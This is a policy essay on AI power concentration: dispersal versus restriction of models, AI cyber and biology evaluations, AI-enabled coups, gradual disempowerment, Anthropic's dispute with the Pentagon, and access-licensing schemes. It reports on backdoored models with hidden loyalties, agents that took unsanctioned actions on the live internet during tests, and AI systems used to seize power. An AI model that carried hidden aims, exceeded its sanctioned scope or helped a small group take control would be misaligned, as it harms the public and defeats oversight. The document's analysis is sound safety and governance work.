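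Open release looks much worse. If a million people download a model, the yearly risk of catastrophe stays below 5 per cent only if the average user has less than about a 1 in 20 million chance of causing one that year. Bostrom's guess for the share of people who would want to cause one is at least twenty times higher, although most of those people would not know how.

### Changing the assumptions

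In practice, holders are not independent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a similar calculation for secret weapons programmes and concedes that real decisions to start one influence each other. Suppose that in 99 years out of 100 nobody knows how to cause a catastrophe with AI, and in the remaining year somebody publishes a method, raising each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe to 10 per cent. Each holder's average chance is still 0.1 per cent a year. With 1,000 holders, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year is now about 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they were independent and 5 per cent for a sole holder, but in the year the method is published, about 100 holders will cause one.

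The victims may not be independent either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, they may fail together. One attack could then disable many hospitals and banks at once. This favours dispersal, as long as the holders have different models rather than copies of the same one.

The break-even point depends even more on the assumption that the losses are equal. If abuse by a sole holder would be ten times as bad as misuse, because a permanent tyranny would outlast the recovery from a disaster, the break-even point rises from 51 holders to 693, counting at most one catastrophe a year. If abuse would be more than twenty times as bad, no number of holders is too many. But if misuse would be ten times as bad as abuse, because it might mean a pandemic that killed billions, the break-even point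 falls to five. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about dispersal because they disagree about whether extinction or permanent subjection is worse.

Holders also differ in what they can do. If only 50 of the 1,000 have a good enough model and enough compute to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk is 4.9 per cent. This is somewhat reassuring while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, but many more holders may have that capability within a year.

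Finally, some of the extra holders may help defend against attacks. The total risk is roughly the number of holders times the chance that each causes a catastrophe, so doubling the number of holders raises the risk unless it also halves that chance. With 1,000 holders, defenders would have to stop about 95 per cent of otherwise successful attacks to bring the yearly risk down to the sole holder's 5 per cent. Whether they can depends on the kind of attack.

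### Novices in a biology laboratory

The danger of spreading control depends partly on whether AI lets an unskilled person do what used to take an expert. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned the volunteers to two groups, letting 76 use the internet but no AI, and 77 use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that usually block dangerous requests.

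Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five people without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and the novices had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

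The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

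Even a modest effect matters when there are many holders. If a better model raised each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by a factor of 1.4, the break-even point would fall from 51 holders to 37. At the top of the range, it would fall to 20. However, success at a laboratory task does not show that someone could cause a catastrophe. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and were given materials that an attacker would have to obtain. But newer models may help more, and the trial did not test people who already had training.

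Developers set their own thresholds for such dangers. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. A month later, Hong and colleagues gave their volunteers several models, including Opus 4. Their trial couldn't rule out a meaningful effect either, so its result doesn't show that the precaution was unwarranted. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. It still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

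These are companies' judgements of their own products. A low risk rating saves them money on safeguards and a high one can be good publicity, so outside tests are better evidence.

### Cyberattacks in tests and in the world

AI's ability to attack computers has improved much faster than its demonstrated ability to help novices with laboratory work. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the 32-step attack on AISI's main simulated network, which is weakly defended. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

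AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test, in which the network had stronger defences and its designers had not planted a way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it.

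A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. That cost would hardly deter an attacker who had the model without its safeguards, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on who has it.

The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than the institute intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

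OpenAI had already reached a similar view of its own model. In September 2026 it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High". The 2025 edition of its safety framework reserved "Critical" for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on the easiest set of attacks against real software and hardware rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for Astra.

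Criminals and states already use AI in cyberattacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets. Claude did most of the work, and the attacks succeeded in a few cases. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports more recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reports that some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one such attack. "AI-assisted" can mean anything from drafting an email to running the whole operation, so these reports are weak evidence of how much AI added.

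Keeping the weights secret did not prevent misuse in the two Claude cases, but it let Anthropic see what was happening and close the accounts. Anthropic could not have done either if the attackers had downloaded the model.

Careful holders can cause harm too. When AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times, agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. These were accidents rather than misuse, but they mean that every additional holder of a powerful agent adds some risk, even if the holder has good intentions.

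### When patching wins

Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for the relative difficulty of attacking and defending. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it by how much each side must invest to win. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use the term for other things, such as the amount of damage. AI could make each attack require less investment and still reduce the total damage, if it helped defenders even more than attackers.

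Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find some of them independently. Defenders fix every flaw they find, so attackers can use only the ones defenders missed.

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Giving both sides a better model helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe described in 2019. Defenders benefit even more from a head start. If they find 90 per cent of the flaws while attackers are still finding 10 per cent, attackers are left with only 1 per cent.

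This works only if owners install the fixes. If attackers and defenders both find 99 of 100 flaws, attackers can still use all 99 against a machine that nobody has updated. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a 2017 finding that turning a flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Haigh now wants organizations to deal with flaws within hours, and to take systems offline if they can't check and update them properly. A bank with a large security team may manage this, but a village clinic with a fifteen-year-old scanner probably can't. AI may also lead companies to produce more software, and more complicated software, which would give defenders more to protect.

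Time is also short because open-weight models may have cyber capabilities like Astra's in 2027, according to British officials cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Restricting today's best models could give defenders a useful year, but it can't replace the repairs.

Biology is much less favourable to defenders, because people cannot be protected as quickly as software can be patched. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but Britain did not approve a vaccine until that December. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* adds that even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Defenders with the best AI could therefore still lose. Buterin's air filtering and the DNA screening that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help, but they take years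 to put in place.

### Where restriction is worth its cost

The case for restriction is strongest where one success could kill enormous numbers of people and defenders can't respond in time.

| Capability | What decides the balance | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making dangerous biological agents | One release can spread by itself, and vaccines take months | Restriction |
| Finding flaws in software that owners update | One fix can protect every user | Dispersal, after a head start for defenders |
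| Attacking old systems that owners can't update | The flaws stay open | Restriction until owners replace or disconnect them |
| Help with designing nuclear weapons | The builder still needs scarce material | Control of the material, with less need to restrict general models |
| Everyday help with letters, leases and study | Misuse does little harm | Dispersal |

It is harder to judge whether spreading AI that can do AI research would make catastrophic misuse more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that it would let more groups develop frontier models, and so make it harder for everyone to agree on a pause. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises the same concern but notes that wider access might also strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. People's views on this will probably depend on whether they fear misuse or domination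 more.

One general-purpose model may also have every capability in the table. The same model that explains a tenancy agreement may be able to help with a biological weapon, and a developer that publishes its weights releases both abilities. Unless the developer can reliably leave out the dangerous ability, it has to judge whether the weights are safe to publish by the most dangerous thing the model can do.

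## What a small group could do with exclusive control

Restricting the most dangerous AI models to a few people protects the public from misuse by outsiders, but not from misuse by those few. How much they could do depends on how many other people they need. David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts", but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". If machines replaced the guards, a ruler might not have to persuade anyone.

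### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers need people to work, fight, run offices and pay taxes, and any of these people can refuse. Charles I ruled England without Parliament for eleven years, until 1640, when he ran short of money for a war with the Scots and had to summon it. When soldiers seized Berlin in March 1920 and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, civil servants ignored his orders, millions of workers went on strike, and he resigned after four days. In August 1991 elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within three days.

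Such refusals can also fail. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the government replaced him and other commanders carried out the order. A ruler who depends on many people may still be a bad one, but each of those people has a chance to refuse. If a ruler needs ten military units and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the ruler instead used ten copies of the same AI system, whoever wrote the system's rules would have decided for all ten. The copies would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance of any refusal would stay near 20 per cent.

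The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites gave workers the vote because they feared revolution. Carvalho (2025) notes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that unrest threatened production as well as the elites' safety. The elites could have offered money instead, but workers had reason to distrust them. Suppose workers can threaten a revolt only one year in ten, after a bad harvest or a lost war, and expect a revolution to be worth 50 to them over the decade. If the elites can raise only 30 in the dangerous year, they must promise the other 20 for later, when nobody can make them pay. The vote solves this because it lets workers tax the rich in the quiet years too. If workers could threaten a revolt every year, the elites could pay them 5 a year and keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this might help explain why imperial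 Germany, with its strong labour movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

Other economists put more weight on competition within the elite, since one faction may gain from bringing in new voters. But if Acemoglu and Robinson are even partly right, a technology that made workers unnecessary and revolts easy to suppress would remove one of the elites' reasons for sharing power. Elites would then risk less by taking away people's vote or ignoring the results.

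### Seizing power on purpose

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group take over a government, even in an established democracy. The plotters might be a head of state and his circle, military officers, or the executives of an AI company. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, and they could refuse.
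2. AI systems become able to do most of those people's work, including the work of soldiers and officials.
3. A few people gain control of these systems, and nobody else can check how they use it.
4. Governments and armies come to rely on the systems.
5. The few take power, and too little depends on anyone else for a refusal to stop them.

The size of the workforce on large projects gives some idea of what the second step would change. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. The leaders of both have had to convince their workers that the work was at least acceptable.

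The argument depends mostly on the third step. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways that step could happen. A government could build AI systems that obey a particular leader instead of the law. Someone could give the systems a hidden loyalty. Or one group could have far more capable systems than everyone else.

Experiments provide some evidence about whether hidden loyalties could be detected and removed. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained models to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared, and that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. In a 2025 exercise, four teams looked for a hidden aim that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, and the team without that access did not. Inspectors with full access may therefore catch a hidden aim that an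 ordinary customer would miss. But these experiments planted quirks in test models, which is very different from creating loyalty to a person that survives years of military use.

The history of coups is only partly reassuring. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but it also cites cases where a few battalions took power because other forces decided not to intervene, so plotters may not need to defeat a whole army. Even if they succeeded, they would control only one country, and the rest of the world would have time to respond.

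### Losing influence without a plot

People might also lose control although nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They serve people partly because people steer them, for example by voting and shopping, and partly because they need human work and thought.
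3. As AI replaces that work, the need shrinks and people also find it harder to steer.
4. AI systems pursue whatever these institutions reward more effectively, including things that are bad for people.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to the others, as when companies spend their profits on changing the law.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence what happens, and may not be able to keep themselves alive.

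The economy is an example of how the second step works. People can usually buy coffee because someone needs their work and pays them for it. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American economic output, and that workers have received about 60 per cent of that output for over a century. If AI did the work, most of the workers' share would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it.

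Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of disempowerment that people could face. In relative disempowerment, people live well on shares or a basic income while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable.

The argument depends most on its second step, because it fails if voting alone is enough to make institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Oil states are the nearest existing comparison. In 2001, Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy in data on 113 countries. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.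 Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one.

Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most of them no longer work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. But they live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those workers. There is no precedent for a government that needs hardly any of its citizens.

The argument also depends on AI improving until it can replace people in nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption of uninterrupted progress in several such accounts. Some jobs may remain hard to automate for a long time, and the people who do them could still strike.

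Spreading control among many holders would do little to prevent this kind of loss. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that lets AI decide, so competition could speed up the change. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### Carvalho's path from markets to broken institutions

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes a path that begins with government policy and ends with an elite that has no use for anyone else. He calls it a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but extreme outcome:

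1. Governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and help to finance and protect them.
2. With cheaper capital and lighter rules, AI companies buy up other industries or raise prices for customers who can no longer do without them.
3. Income tax revenue falls as people lose their jobs. Governments come to depend on the AI companies for money, and the companies gain influence over how to spend it.
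4. Owners of capital no longer need workers, so they stop supporting public schools, healthcare and democracy, while surveillance makes protest harder.
5. Young people see less point in learning skills that AI already has, which makes replacing them easier still.

The fourth step could happen without the first three. Carvalho thinks cheap AI that anyone could run would make it less likely that a few companies take over the economy, but it would still let factory owners do without workers. He imagines a family that owns a car factory and pays tax on its profits and wages. If the family converts the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house, the family no longer sells anything or pays anyone, so there is little left to tax. A feudal lord could not withdraw from other people like this, because he needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith.

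The most important premise is that elites have supported public services and democracy mainly because they needed workers and feared unrest. Acemoglu and Robinson's history supports this premise. For the claim about surveillance, Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition technology after unrest and that these purchases helped reduce further unrest.

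But elites might remain generous if AI made generosity cheap. If a decent living for everyone costs 20 per cent of a country's output today, it would cost 2 per cent of an economy ten times as large. Carvalho would answer that measured output might shrink, since families like the one with the factory would leave the market. Even if he is wrong, people who lived on an elite's goodwill, however comfortable, would be like Pettit's slave with the kindly master.

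His closest precedent is the destruction of indigenous societies under colonial rule, which shows how badly people can fare when those with power over them want their land more than their cooperation. But colonized people usually had no vote in the states that ruled them, so the precedent is weaker evidence that citizens who already have the vote would lose it.

### Why sceptics expect power to stay divided

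Power is widely divided today, and those who hold it will fight to keep it. 80,000 Hours, which considers extreme concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems, notes that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output. It also accepts that strong competition could give ordinary people ever better models, and that AI might make government more transparent.

The change may also be slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions suggests that neither date is very reliable, and models have improved a great deal since the survey.

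States have also usually beaten companies. The East India Company governed much of India and had more than 200,000 soldiers, but in 1858 the British Parliament transferred its powers to the Crown. In November 2020, two days before shares in the financial company Ant Group were due to begin trading, Chinese regulators stopped the sale. Small countries have had less success. In 1954 the CIA helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected government, which had taken land from the American company United Fruit. The company did not have to defeat Guatemala by itself because the US government intervened, though historians disagree about how much the company's interests mattered.

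This record is reassuring about a company that acts alone, but much less so about a president who works with one, which is one of the cases that worry Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. The other safeguards sceptics rely on also help more against some dangers than others.

| What remains | Against a deliberate seizure | Against gradual loss | Against Carvalho's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratories | Helpful unless one pulls far ahead or several collude | Little help, since competition rewards replacing people | Helpful against monopoly, but not against the loss of jobs |
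| Courts | Helpful while soldiers and officials obey them | Little help if nobody breaks the law | Some help, through competition law |
| Armies | Helpful while people serve in them | Little help | Some help, if soldiers would refuse to suppress protests |
| Voters | Little help once plotters ignore elections | Helpful if they act early | Helpful if they act before governments depend on AI companies |
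| Slow adoption | Helpful, because plotters still need people | Allows time to respond, but makes the change harder to notice | Allows time to respond |

Voters resisted AI industry money in the 2026 elections, but officials may still hesitate to offend companies that bring in much of the government's revenue. The sceptics are therefore most convincing when they doubt that a sudden coup will happen in a rich democracy within the next few years, and less convincing when they doubt a slow change in which every step is legal and most people are getting richer.

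### When Anthropic refused the Pentagon

An AI developer can refuse to help, as the Soviet units did in 1991. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* gives the company's account from a court petition. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. That September, it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

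The Pentagon describes wider restrictions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained in a November 2026 television interview that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. An army would have much more reason to object to those limits, since both activities are routine military work.

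On 4 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Freedom Bunker notes that officials normally reserve this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The courts disagreed about the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the department could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude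 to stop it performing tasks the department considered necessary and authorized by contract. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the second designation was still in force.

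The refusal did fairly little to check the state. Michael says the Pentagon no longer uses Claude for "war activities", but Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. The department can also buy from Anthropic's rivals, which aren't bound by Anthropic's terms. The refusal did bring the disagreement before the public and the courts. Anthropic says exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It still completed the largest stock market listing in history that November, but a smaller company might have had to give in.

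The opposite worry is that Anthropic put its own judgement in place of the public's. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers, and an army can't plan properly if a supplier can veto its operations. This worry is serious when the company is the only supplier or can secretly change what its product will do, but much less so when it states its limits openly and the government can use another supplier. American doctors' professional rules, for example, forbid them to take part in executions, but states still decide whether to have the death penalty.

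The appeals court majority feared that Anthropic might change Claude's behaviour, a fear similar to that of hidden loyalties. A government is entitled to demand proof that no supplier can secretly disable its systems. But Judge Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and the department could have protected itself by not using Claude. The designation also stopped contractors from using Claude in their defence work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's petition, which argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. If other companies expect the same treatment, fewer will refuse the department's requests.

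Anthropic also probably did not override a public decision. "All lawful uses" lets officials choose any use that existing laws allow, and legislators wrote many of those laws before AI could sort through a whole population's data. If Congress had debated and approved a particular kind of surveillance, Anthropic could still have declined the work, but it would have had a weaker claim to be protecting the public from its government. As things stood, a few managers at Anthropic stopped a few officials from making that choice with Claude. The managers could have decided the other way just as quickly, and their decision would have changed every copy of Claude that the military used.

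## How to restrict dangerous uses without entrenching those who restrict them

Anthropic's managers could refuse the Pentagon by themselves because the company held Claude's weights, decided who could use the model and for what, and judged whether its own decisions were right. A society could give these three jobs to different bodies, which would let it keep a dangerous capability away from most people without leaving every decision about it to the same few people.

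### Holding, permitting and judging

Under British gun law, a farmer keeps the shotgun, the police decide whether he may have it, and a court hears his appeal if they refuse. In 1748, the French philosopher Montesquieu gave a general reason for dividing power like this when he warned that a judge who also made the laws would have arbitrary power over citizens' lives.

The division is harder to maintain for AI, because whoever holds a model's weights can run the model without anyone's permission. A developer's own staff could use the model to attack a competitor while the permitting body was checking customers. The permitting body therefore needs authority over the developer's internal use too, and the judges need records that the developer can't edit.

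The separate bodies also have to reach their own conclusions. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want checks and balances among people, states, companies and the most advanced AI systems, which they treat as a fourth centre of power. Such checks would fail if a developer, a regulator and an auditor all relied on the same model to assess an application.

### One cyber model under three arrangements

Suppose a model can break into well-defended networks. A small security firm in Nairobi wants to use it to test a hospital's old computers, with the hospital's consent.

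| | The developer decides everything | A public body issues licences | Several parties approve jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The developer | The developer | The developer, but others hold parts of the key needed to decrypt them |
| Who permits the firm's use | The developer | The licensing body, under published criteria | The developer, the licensing body and an independent evaluator |
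| Who judges the decision | The developer | A court or tribunal | Each party checks the others, and a court hears appeals |
| What the firm can do if refused | Apply again or try a rival | Demand reasons and appeal | Find out who objected, and appeal |
| Main danger | The developer favours its own interests | Industry or the government captures the body | The parties deadlock or collude |

The developer knows the model best and can answer quickly, but it may also sell security services that compete with the Nairobi firm's. A licensing body has no competing product to sell, and it must give reasons that a court can review. Large companies could still lobby for criteria that only they can meet, and a government could refuse licences to its critics, so the court has to be independent of both. The firm would also need the right to appeal in the developer's country.

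How well joint approval works depends on how many parties must agree. Suppose each of three parties approves 10 per cent of dangerous applicants and refuses 10 per cent of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who must approve | Dangerous applicants approved | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

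Requiring all three parties to agree keeps out nearly every attacker but turns away more than a quarter of defenders. The two-out-of-three rule keeps out more attackers and turns away fewer defenders than a single party would, but this advantage shrinks if the parties tend to make the same mistakes.

Three reviews of every application would also be slow and expensive. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need advanced cyber capabilities. A licensing body whose decisions can be appealed suits ordinary applications better. Joint approval is worth the delay and expense for rare decisions that are hard to reverse, such as giving someone a copy of the weights or changing the criteria for everybody.

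### How OpenAI and Anthropic chose their users

Developers made most of these decisions in 2026. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations in April through Project Glasswing, and announced about 150 more on 2 June. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic looked for organizations whose software was so widely used that a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Within weeks, the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws.

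This was a sensible way to choose the first users, but Anthropic both wrote the criterion and applied it. Even American government agencies had to negotiate for access, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

In June the government took over the choice of who could use Mythos 5. Two weeks after forcing Anthropic to withdraw the model, it let the company restore access for more than 100 American companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that officials did not reveal how they vetted these organizations. Nobody could check the government's criteria or appeal against its choices, which is a better objection than Sam Altman's complaint about "the government picking the customers". OpenAI picks its own customers for such models, and it is no more accountable to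 the public than the government is.

By October both companies had application schemes with several levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers: one for defensive work, one for authorized attacks that test a network, and one for tests of systems such as power grids. The American government helps review applications for the highest tier. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two main tiers, Blue and Red, and a separate approval for the specialized model GPT-6 Cyber.

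| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the company considers | The applicant's work, identity, security, customers and legal environment | The applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the likely benefit to cybersecurity |
| What individuals can apply for | The lowest tier | Daybreak Blue |
| What a refused applicant can do | Apply again after seven days | Try again only if the website offers another attempt |
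| Appeal to an outside body | None | None |

Anthropic might give the Nairobi firm access. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. It also needs separate approval to work for clients. But Anthropic said in October that it also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. This worry is reasonable, but the firm can't change Kenyan law. A public body that refused the firm on this ground would have to defend its view of Kenya in court.

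OpenAI gives refused applicants less recourse. An earlier version of its help page stated that verification "does not support retries or appeals". OpenAI has since allowed some people another attempt, but its support staff still can't overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI had repeatedly refused him, even though Anthropic had accepted him at once and OpenAI had approved one of his teammates.

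Some users also lost access that OpenAI had already granted. OpenAI admitted its error and apologized, but told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. One of them wrote in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) that he had used the service for more than a month and that the new check found him ineligible. These reports come from the users themselves. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its decisions, but without an appeal, no one outside the company could find out.

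Both companies also sell security products. A company that makes a tool for finding software flaws may therefore have to ask a competitor for the model it needs. Neither is known to have refused a competitor access to protect its own products, but an independent licensing body would remove the incentive to do so.

### The evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would judge its conduct from inside the company, and Altman then promised outsiders "employee-like access" to OpenAI for the same purpose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy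 of a model that its staff use.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders may see, which risks they investigate and what they publish.

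Anthropic has since carried out much of its pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received office space, company computers and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may redact some material, such as customer data and details of how its models work, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

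Three weeks later, METR published its first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The report gives its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers must still take much of the reasoning on trust.

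Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But Accenture, the first evaluator it named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, and their access is narrower.

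| Organization | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, with six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, in a six-week pilot |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

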